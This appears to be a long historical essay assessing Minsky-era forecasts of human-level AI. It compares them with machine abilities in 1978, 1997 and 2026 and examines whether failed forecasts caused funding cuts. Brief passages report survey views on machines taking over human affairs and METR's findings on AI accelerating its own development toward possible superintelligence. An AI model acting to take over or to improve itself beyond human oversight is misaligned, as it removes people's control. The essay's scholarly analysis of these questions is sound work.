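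If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly over its 30 years, half of all the respondents expected human-level AI by about 2013. The "15 years" that Darrach reported as a common remark in 1970 was therefore much shorter than the typical forecast.

The respondents gave no probabilities, but their shares can be treated as one forecaster's probabilities for a rough comparison with Minsky. His 1967 forecast, which ran out in 1997 at the latest, has a Brier score of 0.81 if he was 90 percent sure of it. Assuming the same even spread, about 32 percent of respondents expected human-level AI by 1997, which gives a score of 0.10. About 59 percent expected it within 50 years, by 2022, which gives a score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. As a group, the respondents were too optimistic, but much less so than Minsky.

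Michie also asked about the consequences of success, and most respondents thought it would enrich human intellectual and cultural life. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Minsky's warnings about control were therefore not eccentric in 1972, even among people who expected human-level AI to be a long way off.

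Michie avoided giving a date. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that he could offer only a sample of opinion. He listed seven abilities that a simple but complete thinking machine would need, including making plans, recovering from mistakes and learning general lessons from experience. Each existed in some experimental program, and he thought that primitive machines with all of them were "not very far off". But researchers understood learning general lessons least, and he considered that ability central to intelligence. He left open how long it would take to get from a primitive machine to a nearly human one.

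Michie considered a robot's trip to the tobacconist's shop a much harder mission than Apollo's flights to the moon. The Apollo software had little need to plan, because engineers had foreseen almost every situation, but the robot might meet a locked door, a blocked staircase or rain on the way.

### Doubts among the researchers

By 1973 AI researchers were on the defensive, especially in Britain, where the mathematician James Lighthill had written a critical report for the government's science funders. In June the journalist Allen Hammond wrote in *Science* that AI "has outlived the excess optimism" of its early years, but that people still judged it by the promises of that time, which many researchers thought unfair. SIGART (1973), the newsletter of an American society of AI researchers, reprinted the article. Hammond was too generous to the field, because that same month Minsky and Papert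 told ARPA that they would be surprised if any of their milestones took three years.

Two critics at MIT thought the problem went deeper than a few old promises. One was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had written ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences back on them. If someone mentioned that their mother looked after them, it might ask who else in the family did. ELIZA understood nothing, and it disturbed Weizenbaum that people confided in it anyway. His experience shows how easily a fluent program can impress an observer, including a magazine reporter.

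In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand over decisions that call for wisdom or compassion to computers, whatever computers become able to do. He also dismissed the forecasts. Reviewing a book on Japanese computing for The New York Review of Books in 1983, he quoted Simon and Newell's old claim that machines would soon handle the whole range of problems that the human mind had tackled, and called that ambition "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". The generation Minsky had allowed for his own forecast still had nine to 14 years to run, and Weizenbaum was right that it would end without success, though "absurd" has aged less well than "premature" would have.

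Drew McDermott worked in the field himself and had written TOPLE, the MIT program that guessed at what a speaker left unsaid. In a passage of "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976) that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the field had "always been on the border of respectability", and therefore on the border of crackpottery. He wanted to keep it respectable by getting his colleagues to stop fooling themselves.

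McDermott complained mainly about names. A researcher who calls the central part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program is supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood anything. He thought the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which solved puzzles, had by itself caused a great deal of needless excitement. He also complained that researchers described a preliminary version of a program, promised a better one and never built it. The next student then had no working program to build on, and little credit to gain from a problem that everyone believed was solved.

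This criticism bears on how the laboratory's leaders judged their distance from human-level AI. Minsky and Papert had told ARPA in June 1973 that the topics they had already considered made up "a significant fraction" of what intelligence required. Someone who judges programs by their names will think machines can already plan, learn, see and understand, and will conclude that little remains to be done. If the programs do less than their names suggest, that person will overestimate progress and be too confident in any forecast based on it.

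## What machines could do when the dates came due

Once a deadline passed, people could compare the forecast with the best machines of the day. Four of the forecasts have deadlines, though two of the dates depend on how a reader interprets the wording.

| Forecast | Counting from | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three to eight years" (the disputed *Life* quotation) | November 1970 | November 1973 to November 1978 | Missed |
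| "Give us 15 years" (unnamed colleagues in *Life*) | November 1970 | 1985 | Missed |
| "Within a generation" (Minsky's textbook) | 1967 | 1992 to 1997 | Missed |
| "Within our lifetime" (Minsky's remark) | 1961 | January 2016 for Minsky himself, the 2030s for his youngest listeners | Had not happened by 2016 |

### The best machines of 1978

The *Life* timetable ran out a few weeks after a well-known chess bet was settled. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet McCarthy and Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and Papert later joined their side. Levy won the bet in September 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ points to 1½. The terms were clear, so this is one of the easiest forecasts of the period to score, and McCarthy, Michie and Papert were wrong. Darrach was also wrong to expect MIT's program to outplay the masters by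 about 1975.

Choosing antibiotics was, like chess, one of the things computers did best. MYCIN, a Stanford program, chose them for serious infections by applying several hundred rules its builders had collected from doctors. In a test published in 1979, specialists judged its prescriptions for meningitis patients acceptable 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than those of any human doctor in the comparison. But its rules covered only bacteria and drugs, and did not include the fact that patients can die. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN, if told a patient had cholera, would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient might have died of dehydration.

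Programs had also begun to follow very simple stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote SAM, which relied on scripts, lists of what normally happens in a familiar situation such as a restaurant meal. Given a story in which a man ordered lobster, paid and left, SAM could answer that he had eaten the lobster, because eating comes between ordering and paying in the script, but no script would have helped it with a play whose characters lie about their motives.

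Robots were further behind. In 1979 Moravec's cart at Stanford crossed a room full of chairs without help. It moved about a meter at a time, then stopped for ten minutes or more to process its camera images. A 20-meter course took about five hours. At the speed Darrach reported for Shakey, the same trip would have taken 11 seconds.

The *Life* forecast failed because none of these machines could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics or have a fight, and a computer could tell only jokes that somebody had typed in.

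### From 1985 to 2016

By 1985, the end of the colleagues' 15-year forecast, companies were buying expert systems, programs that, like MYCIN, applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. Digital Equipment saved money with one called XCON, which could only work out which parts a customer's computer order needed.

Minsky's generation ended in 1997 at the latest. In May of that year, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½. A few months earlier, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Also in 1997, Dragon Systems began selling software that turned continuous speech into text. In the textbook, Minsky had named games, abstract mathematics and ordinary language as areas where machines had made a start, and there had since been real progress in all three.

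Deep Blue's win was nevertheless poor evidence that the problem of creating AI was "substantially solved". The machine could not play checkers, and an IBM engineer sat opposite Kasparov to move its pieces. A child watching could have said that a piece knocked off the table would fall and that Kasparov was upset about losing, but Deep Blue could not represent either fact.

The fairest test of Minsky and Papert's plan was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand. In 1970 they had told ARPA that a powerful intelligence could manage with fewer than a million statements. By 1995 Lenat's team had entered about a million, after roughly 100 person-years of work. Cyc could draw some sensible conclusions from them, but it still could not hold an ordinary conversation, and it never reached the point Minsky and Papert had hoped for, where a program knows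 enough to learn the rest by reading. The later success of language models, which learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text, suggests that a million statements were too few and that hand-written statements were the wrong material.

Humor was a small exception to the general failure. JAPE, a program from Edinburgh, composed punning riddles, including one whose answer was "a cereal killer". In a study published in 1997, children recognized its riddles as jokes but preferred riddles from joke books.

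In 1997 programs still could not reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph, follow the plot of a film or plan a weekend away. These abilities are large parts of intellect, so Minsky was wrong to predict that few parts would remain beyond machines.

Three days after Minsky died in January 2016, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player at Go, a game much harder for computers than chess. Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo excelled at one game, and no machine in Minsky's lifetime came close to surpassing people in general intelligence.

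### The five tasks in late 2026

The table compares the abilities listed in *Life* with those of machines in late 2026, separating what somebody has demonstrated from what machines do routinely.

| Task | Mental or physical | Demonstrated | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Shakespeare | Mental | Yes, probably better than the average adult | Yes |
| Grease a car | Physical | Only parts of car maintenance, in prepared bays | No |
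| Play office politics | Mental | Bargaining and alliances, mostly in games and contests | Office work is, politics is not |
| Tell a joke | Mental | Yes | Yes |
| Have a fight (an argument) | Mental | Yes | Yes |
| Have a fight (with fists) | Physical | Yes, with people at the controls | No |

Literature is the most thoroughly tested item. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) put 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars to 17 language models, and experts marked the replies against ideal answers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 72.3 percent of the maximum.

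Some questions are traps. One quotes Othello calling Desdemona an "excellent wretch" and asks how the speech shows his jealousy. A good answer must point out that Othello does not suspect her yet, and that "wretch" could be a term of great tenderness in Shakespeare's time. Another question rewrites Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of an AI chatbot, and all 17 models scored zero for explaining what the change of style did to the speech. The models averaged only 35.1 percent on the literary questions, although they included some small models and two that had not been trained to answer questions.

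Foster and colleagues compared models with specialists, but the standard in the *Life* quotation is only "an average human being". Two other experiments come closer to that standard. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models an entire novel and a passage of criticism with a quotation missing, and asked them to find the quotation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 25 of 40 cases. A human expert with a literature degree who had read the novels found it in 22, according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives the expert 50 percent, or 20. The margin of three is slim, and the expert was one of the paper's two authors, but most adults would surely have done worse than the expert.

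In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to interpret three poems. Those who saw one AI interpretation beside each poem wrote better analyses and enjoyed the poems more than those who worked alone. About half of those shown the AI interpretations said they had not used them, so the experiment cannot show exactly how they helped. Still, the AI interpretations were probably no worse than the readers' own, since worse ones would be unlikely to improve the readers' work.

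Mechanics now rarely grease cars, because manufacturers seal most of the joints that used to need it, so changing fluids and tires is the nearest equivalent. Tesla's *Gearbox Fluid* (2026), a page of its service manual, specifies an "automatic oil change machine" for one job in China, but still allows 0.6 hours of labor for it. SmartBay, a robotic system from the company Automated Tire, changes and balances tires without taking the wheels off the car. Axios' *AI robot can change your tires in half the time* (2026) links its launch to a shortage of technicians. The company claims that one operator can run three bays, according to The Robot Report, and Fox News notes that a worker still monitors the process. Carscoops says many questions remain about how well it works.

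SmartBay does one job in a place built for it, so it is closer to the laboratory's 1975 bearing-assembly robot than to the technician that Minsky and Papert promised ARPA. Flexible robots exist mainly in laboratories. In *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly*, Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026) let language models control a robot that takes vehicles apart. The models completed every task with a prepared set of tools, but 43.3 percent of attempts failed when they had to discover the robot's functions automatically. These were small models, and a larger one might well do better. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that carmakers are also bringing in humanoid robots, but that experts doubt the promised gains in efficiency. Nobody is known to have demonstrated a robot that can get under an unfamiliar car and service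 it without help.

Office politics is the hardest of the mental tasks to judge, because it mixes ordinary work with reading other people. The work is the easier part. In OpenAI's GDPval test, specialists compare documents, spreadsheets and plans made by AI with those made by experienced professionals, without knowing which is which. By December 2025, they rated the work of OpenAI's best model as good as or better than the professionals' in about 71 percent of comparisons. The assignments are well defined, and a person can explain each one in a few paragraphs.

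Evidence about the political half comes mostly from games and trials. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private, form alliances and break them. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model found suppliers for odd requests, but employees talked it into discounts and free goods that an experienced office politician would have refused, and the shop lost money. Models have improved a great deal since, but nobody has yet published a trial in which a machine spends months among colleagues, protecting its position and guessing what they want.

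Chatbots routinely tell jokes, and the results are decent. In a 2025 experiment, people rated an AI model's captions for internet memes as funnier on average than those by human participants, though people wrote the funniest individual captions. Understanding jokes can be harder than making them. Foster and colleagues describe a question in which a woman asks a man in a bright shirt where he got "this number", meaning a gardener's telephone number. He replies that he picked it up in a vintage shop, and they laugh, because "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. The incorrect explanation from one model, GPT-OSS 120B, was that he had bought a record with a song about a gardener.

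If "have a fight" means an argument, machines can compete with people. In another 2025 experiment, 900 people debated either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. The closest machines have come to a physical fight is robot kickboxing. In May 2025 Chinese state television broadcast a tournament in Hangzhou between humanoid robots made by Unitree. The robots punched, kicked, fell over and got up again, but human operators directed them from outside the ring.

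Machines have therefore done much better at the mental tasks than the physical ones. There was an early hint of this at the laboratory, where SAINT passed calculus examinations years before any machine there could see a cube. The usual definition of human-level AI does not require the car or the fight, and of the remaining tasks only office politics is still seriously in doubt.

### Genius level in a few months

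According to the *Life* quotation, a machine would first reach average human intelligence, then educate itself to genius level within a few months. Machines have not developed in that order. Deep Blue was better than any human at chess when no computer could follow a children's film, and AI systems now help build their successors, though no robot can service a car.

The best measurement of that help comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as finding that the past year had brought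 as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before October 2025.

METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The size of the acceleration is less certain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

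Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that power, and AI assistance speeds up only the gains in efficiency.

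Suppose computing power and efficiency each normally contribute one unit of progress per year. Doubling the total to four units while computing power still contributes one requires three from efficiency. Finding more efficient methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace with the same computing power for experiments requires nine times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

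Both ends of METR's range are compatible with AI speeding up research, but they require very different amounts of labor growth. By the same arithmetic, if overall progress is 1.1 times as fast, efficiency needs to improve only 1.2 times as fast, and labor needs to grow by a factor of about 1.4. If overall progress is 2.9 times as fast, labor needs to grow by a factor of about 23.

At double the pace, a year's progress takes six months. In chess, about 30 years separated Greenblatt's program, which could beat some amateurs in 1967, from Deep Blue. Covering that distance in six months would require progress 60 times as fast. Chess is only one skill, and progress in some other fields has been much faster, but doubling the pace is nowhere near enough to take a machine from average to genius in the few months that the *Life* quotation describes.

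The claim in *Life* depends on each better model speeding up work on the next. Cotra calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR's summary of its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Chan and Huamani report METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. METR also warned that the acceleration might be confined to tasks a computer can grade, and that messier work may not have sped up as much.

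Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, to roughly double the normal pace. METR's researchers thought it plausible in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Cotra thought the evidence showed that the company had passed the doubling threshold too. Cotra also quotes an early November securities filing in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

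People close to the field had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (not the Richard Greenblatt who wrote the chess program) had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Minsky's 1966 argument that programs able to improve themselves would do so quickly therefore has more support now than at any time since. But the evidence so far is of people improving AI with AI's help, and Minsky described programs that would improve themselves without people.

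### How late the forecasts were

It is hard to say how far a forecast missed, because people don't agree on when, or whether, human-level AI arrived. Some definitions are based on work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a system could converse brilliantly without meeting that standard. Other definitions are based on mental ability. In 2025 a group of researchers proposed comparing machines with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory. They rated GPT-5, OpenAI's best model that summer, a little under 60 percent of the way to human level. It lost many points because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next, a weakness that hardly matters in an examination but would disqualify a person from most office jobs.

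Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer could chat by text well enough that an average questioner would mistake it for a human at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes. In 2025, questioners mistook GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, but few researchers concluded that human-level AI had arrived.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who succeeded Winston as the laboratory's director, complained about this vagueness in 2018. He wrote that several groups described their goal as artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI, but shared little in their approaches or measures of progress. He also told journalists not to come back in ten years and ask where it was, because it was not coming "any time soon". Those ten years end in 2028, and his forecast may prove wrong under some of today's definitions.

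On the loosest plausible reading, human-level AI is a computer system that matches the average adult on most mental tasks lasting up to a few hours. A reasonable date for that is 2025, and choosing 2023 or 2026 instead would change the figures by only a year or two. On the strictest plausible reading, one machine must do all five tasks in *Life*, including the physical ones, without help and for as long as the job lasts. That had not happened by December 2026, so the strict column gives only the delay so far.

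| Forecast and its latest deadline | Years allowed | Years late, loose reading | Years late so far, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Life* quotation, 1978 | 8 | 47 | 48 |
| Colleagues' "15 years", 1985 | 15 | 40 | 41 |
| "Within a generation", 1997 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Minsky's own lifetime, January 2016 | 55 | 9 | 10 |

Even on the loose reading, human-level AI took about seven times as long as the longest wait in the *Life* quotation, nearly four times as long as the colleagues' estimate and about twice as long as the generation Minsky predicted. The forecasts he signed were therefore much closer than the one he denied. Estimates for long projects are often off by a factor of two, but an error of a factor of seven means the speaker misjudged what kind of project it was.

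Minsky's 1961 remark held up best, partly because it was the least precise. A student who was 20 when he made it would be 85 in 2026, and could say that machines had come to match most people at most mental tasks in that student's lifetime. But Minsky spoke of machines that "surpass us", and the student might reasonably wait for one that can also hold an office job for a year.

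## Whether the forecasts raised funders' expectations and caused a backlash

By November 1978, when the last date in the *Life* quotation passed, AI's troubles with its funders were already several years old. The usual explanation is that researchers made bold forecasts like Minsky's, government agencies believed them and funded the work, and the agencies cut the money when the machines disappointed. According to this account, the result was the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and confidence in the 1970s. Garvey (2018) gives this explanation in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. He writes that when a new decade opened without thinking machines, ARPA "sobered up" and began to cut funding, and AI researchers could no longer make promises that anyone would believe.

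Something very like this did happen in machine translation. In 1954, after a well-publicized demonstration that turned some Russian sentences into English, the Georgetown University linguist Léon Dostert said that computers might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Military agencies paid for a decade of research. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported that nobody had yet translated a general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of it. American funding then dried up, as Haigh notes in his article on the AI winter. Dostert had given a date, the agencies were paying for what he forecast, and experts checked whether it had been achieved before the funding stopped. Showing that MIT's forecasts caused a backlash would require the same kind of evidence.

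### How ARPA paid for the laboratory

Minsky told the Academy of Achievement that Licklider decided around 1963 to give him a million dollars a year. At first Minsky could not spend it all, because "there weren't that many people in the world to hire". He said that he could do two projects where most managers would have to choose between them, and that this lasted until the mid-1970s.

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, gives a slightly lower figure. Project MAC had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, or about $770,000. The two figures are roughly consistent, since Minsky was recalling a round number decades later and the AI group's share may have grown. Prices have risen about tenfold since 1963, so the group was spending $8 million to $11 million a year in today's money, with few specific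 objectives.

Licklider justified this to the Pentagon by arguing that AI was the key to advanced systems for military command. His idea of AI included theorem proving, pattern recognition, graphics and drawing tablets. It was so broad that Minsky, McCarthy and Newell could work for 10 to 15 years while hardly thinking about immediate applications. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, considers this freedom ARPA's indispensable contribution to the field. Haigh is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, as writing that if the field was a servant of the military, it "enjoyed a wildly indulgent master".

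Money given on these terms is hard to connect with a broken promise, because ARPA had not asked for a particular machine by a particular date. But the arrangement depended heavily on which officials were in charge. Licklider later ran Project MAC and then went back to ARPA for a second term. Minsky's 1989 interview covered how ARPA's attitude to AI varied with its directors. A change of director could therefore end the golden age even if no forecast had failed.

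### Whether forecasts brought in the money

Garvey argues that the forecasts raised funders' expectations and caused a backlash. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted in print that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. Garvey credits their predictions with leading the newly formed ARPA to pay close attention to AI and then to fund its pioneers at unprecedented levels.

The dates are consistent with the idea that forecasts attracted ARPA's money, but little other evidence supports it. ARPA's computing office opened only in 1962. Newell wrote in 1984 that the agency's effort, or anything like it, "had not been in our wildest imaginings", so he was not seeking that money in 1958. The boldest forecasters, Simon and Newell, worked at what became Carnegie Mellon, and their group should have been the favorite if forecasts had attracted ARPA. But Haigh reports that most of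 ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford, and that Carnegie was not initially funded on the same scale. In 1963 Minsky's best-known forecast was still that machines "may" surpass people within a lifetime.

Personal acquaintance explains the pattern better, since Licklider knew Minsky well and had been on the MIT faculty. Licklider had no fixed date in mind for human-level AI.

Forecasts clearly raised the public's expectations. The National Research Council describes how early successes led researchers to project bold visions, which grew into excessive claims as they reached the public. The *Life* article is one example. Garvey points to a Labor Department bibliography that listed more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963 on the effects of automation and similar technology, and to President Kennedy's view that unemployment caused by technology was the major domestic challenge of the 1960s.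 But much of the worry about automation concerned factory machinery, and it did not come from the officials who signed ARPA's contracts.

Haigh's own account contains a better argument for Garvey's side. AI in its first decades produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential, so the field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was "just around the corner". If Minsky did this with ARPA officials, he probably did it in conversation, which leaves few records. The case that forecasts kept the money coming is therefore stronger than the case that they started it, but it rests on researchers' motive for making such forecasts to sponsors, because nobody has produced a record of them doing so.

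### Moravec's web of exaggeration

Garvey relies mainly on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who told the historian Daniel Crevier that many researchers had been caught up in "a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first promises to ARPA were much too optimistic, he said, and they delivered considerably less. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. He said people at the agency eventually felt duped and decided to teach some of the researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

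The mechanism Moravec described can make a laboratory look worse while its work gets better. Suppose a group promises ten results and delivers four, then promises 12 and delivers five, then promises 15 and delivers six. It has improved every time, but the shortfall has grown from six to nine. An official who reads only the proposals and final reports will see a group falling further behind.

Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford for most of the 1970s. He could say what people around him felt about their proposals, but he was not writing proposals himself, and he spoke to Crevier about 20 years later. He referred to "many researchers" and "some of these people" without naming MIT.

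MIT's proposals fit his description only in part. The promises grew between the cautious request of December 1970 and the three-year milestones of June 1973. But the laboratory's next plan, in September 1973, set a later date for the main milestone, which it would not have done if it had felt unable to promise less than before.

Another possible cause of the milestones, besides the one Moravec gave, is that ARPA had begun to want something definite. Licklider had not asked groups to list their next results, so they did not need to exaggerate them to keep their money, and the pressure to promise came only when results were demanded. In *Oral history interview with Patrick H. Winston* (1990), Winston also discussed how DARPA's support had changed over time and how it influenced the design of projects.

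### A law against aimless defense research

That demand for results had begun by 1969. Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's computing office that year and set up a formal AI program, divided into subprograms. AI now had its own budget line, which Roberts had to justify to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress. Researchers began to feel boxed in, and the National Research Council judges that "to a certain extent they were".

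In the same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" use in a specific military function. The Vietnam War had made many Americans uneasy about the military's influence over university science. The original amendment dates from that year, though Haigh and other writers on the AI winter put it in 1973. Congress softened the wording a year after passing it, but by then officials had got used to asking what each project would do for the armed forces.

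The law dates from 1969, a year before the *Life* article and four years before the earliest date forecast in it. No forecast by an MIT leader had yet come due. Mansfield objected to the military paying for such research at all, so even if Minsky's group had already built a machine that could read Shakespeare, the laboratory would still have had to explain what use the Navy had for it.

ARPA's change in attitude, which Minsky blamed for the handover to Winston in 1972, also came before those deadlines. Officials can lose faith in a forecast before its date arrives, and Simon and Newell's ten-year chess forecast had expired in 1968 with no computer close to the title. But in explaining why ARPA became stricter, the National Research Council cites Roberts's budget, the amendment and, from 1973, the British report by Lighthill, and does not cite a missed forecast.

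### The Lighthill report

In Britain, by contrast, the report that damaged AI research does mention forecasts. Its author, Sir James Lighthill, was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. The chairman of the Science Research Council, which paid for most British university science, had asked him for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He dated his report July 1972, and the council published it in 1973.

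The council wanted a report partly because applications for AI money were increasing. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also describes concern at the council that British AI wasn't delivering the promised results. It reports that a department at Edinburgh was so divided over administration and access to computers that the university considered moving one research group out. According to *Lighthill 1973 Report*, an online history, Edinburgh was also pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing support from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

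In his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, Lighthill approved of two kinds of work, practical automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system. He objected to the work between them, which he called building robots. He meant machines and programs that imitate human abilities in a toy setting, without doing a useful job or explaining how people do it. Supporters claimed this work would unite the field, but Lighthill thought it had failed to. Programs succeeded only when programmers had supplied a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid increase in the number of possibilities a general program must consider as its store of knowledge grows.

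Lighthill then asked whether old forecasts should count against the field. Some researchers had told him that their early ideas about robots were naive and that they now knew what was realistic. He admitted that it might therefore be fairer to judge them by their achievements, but decided that some comparison with the forecasts was justified because people were still making "wild predictions". Able and respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base", and that machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence by 2000.

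The Lighthill case is the clearest recorded example of forecasts of human-level AI damaging the field's standing with a funder. The new forecasts made Lighthill more willing to hold the old ones against the field.

Lighthill did not name the letter-writers. The 51 people he thanked for published work, letters or conversation include Minsky and Winograd, but also McCarthy, Michie, Raphael and a "J. Good", presumably the British statistician I. J. Good, often called Jack. According to Muehlhauser, Good forecast in 1970 that a machine far beyond human intelligence would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. That fits the forecast for 2000 better than anything Minsky had signed. Lighthill said the list was incomplete, so the letter-writers may not be on it. Nothing in the report connects the forecasts with MIT.

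MIT appears conspicuously in Lighthill's report only once, as an exception to his pessimism. Some researchers told him that they had shared his gloom until they read Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU, so he added a postscript about it. He praised the thesis warmly but noted that a large computer and very subtle programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table of blocks. He argued that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject. Minsky and Papert had given ARPA a similar warning about SHRDLU's narrowness, though they were far more hopeful about overcoming it.

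Lighthill also made forecasts. He expected the field to split up over the next 25 years as each part grew closer to its applications, and by 1997 researchers in vision, speech and robotics were largely working separately. He also reported a general view that highly general programs able to learn from a large store of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century. That was right, which makes him a better forecaster than his correspondents. He did worse on handwriting, which seemed to him completely out of reach for machines. By the late 1990s banks were using computers to read handwritten checks.

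### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy replied to Lighthill from Stanford in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He complained that Lighthill's scheme left out what AI researchers mainly did, or should do, which was to study the structure of problems and of the information needed to solve them, regardless of who or what was solving them. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer.

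McCarthy thought several of the disappointments Lighthill described were beside the point. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that worked by ordinary engineering. McCarthy replied that such a system has radio signals to follow and a runway guaranteed to be clear, and that a machine would need AI to land on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the purpose of heuristics was to reduce it.

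However, McCarthy conceded the point about forecasts under the heading "Did We Deserve It?". He wrote that every so often somebody invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once it has the necessary facts, and gave as examples PLANNER, the MIT language behind SHRDLU, and Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. He said that faith in these two had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times, and that the inventors "were mistaken". He added that it would be a great relief to everyone else if such people expressed their hopes more guardedly.

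McCarthy was defending the field when he wrote this, so he had no motive to invent the complaint. It is also the only complaint by a colleague in this dispute that directly concerns MIT. But he did not quote the PLANNER prediction or say who had made it. Carl Hewitt introduced PLANNER in 1969, so McCarthy cannot have meant Minsky's forecasts of 1961 and 1967. He may have had the *Life* article in mind, or something that Hewitt or another enthusiast had published. He complained that such predictions embarrassed other researchers, but did not claim that they had cost MIT any money.

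Britain did cut its funding for AI. The online history describes a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade and extended to the funding body. According to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. Forecasts contributed to this, but so did the quarrels at Edinburgh. If Haigh is right about how Lighthill's report was commissioned, the council had largely made up its mind before Lighthill started work.

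### Heilmeier's questions

According to the National Research Council, the Lighthill report also led the Defense Department to set up a panel, including some leading AI researchers, to assess DARPA's work in the field. The panel raised some of the same doubts. Its findings informed George Heilmeier, an engineer from the electronics company RCA who was then a senior defense research official and became DARPA's director in 1975.

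Heilmeier asked everyone who wanted money the same questions. What are you trying to do, in plain language? How do people do it today, and what is new in your approach? Who cares? What will it cost, and how long will it take? What midterm and final exams will show whether it worked?

The laboratory's 1973 circuit-repair robot would have done fairly well on George Heilmeier's questions for research proposals, since it had a clear goal, a time limit and a test of success. His question "Who cares?" would have been harder to answer for the robot that made instant coffee.

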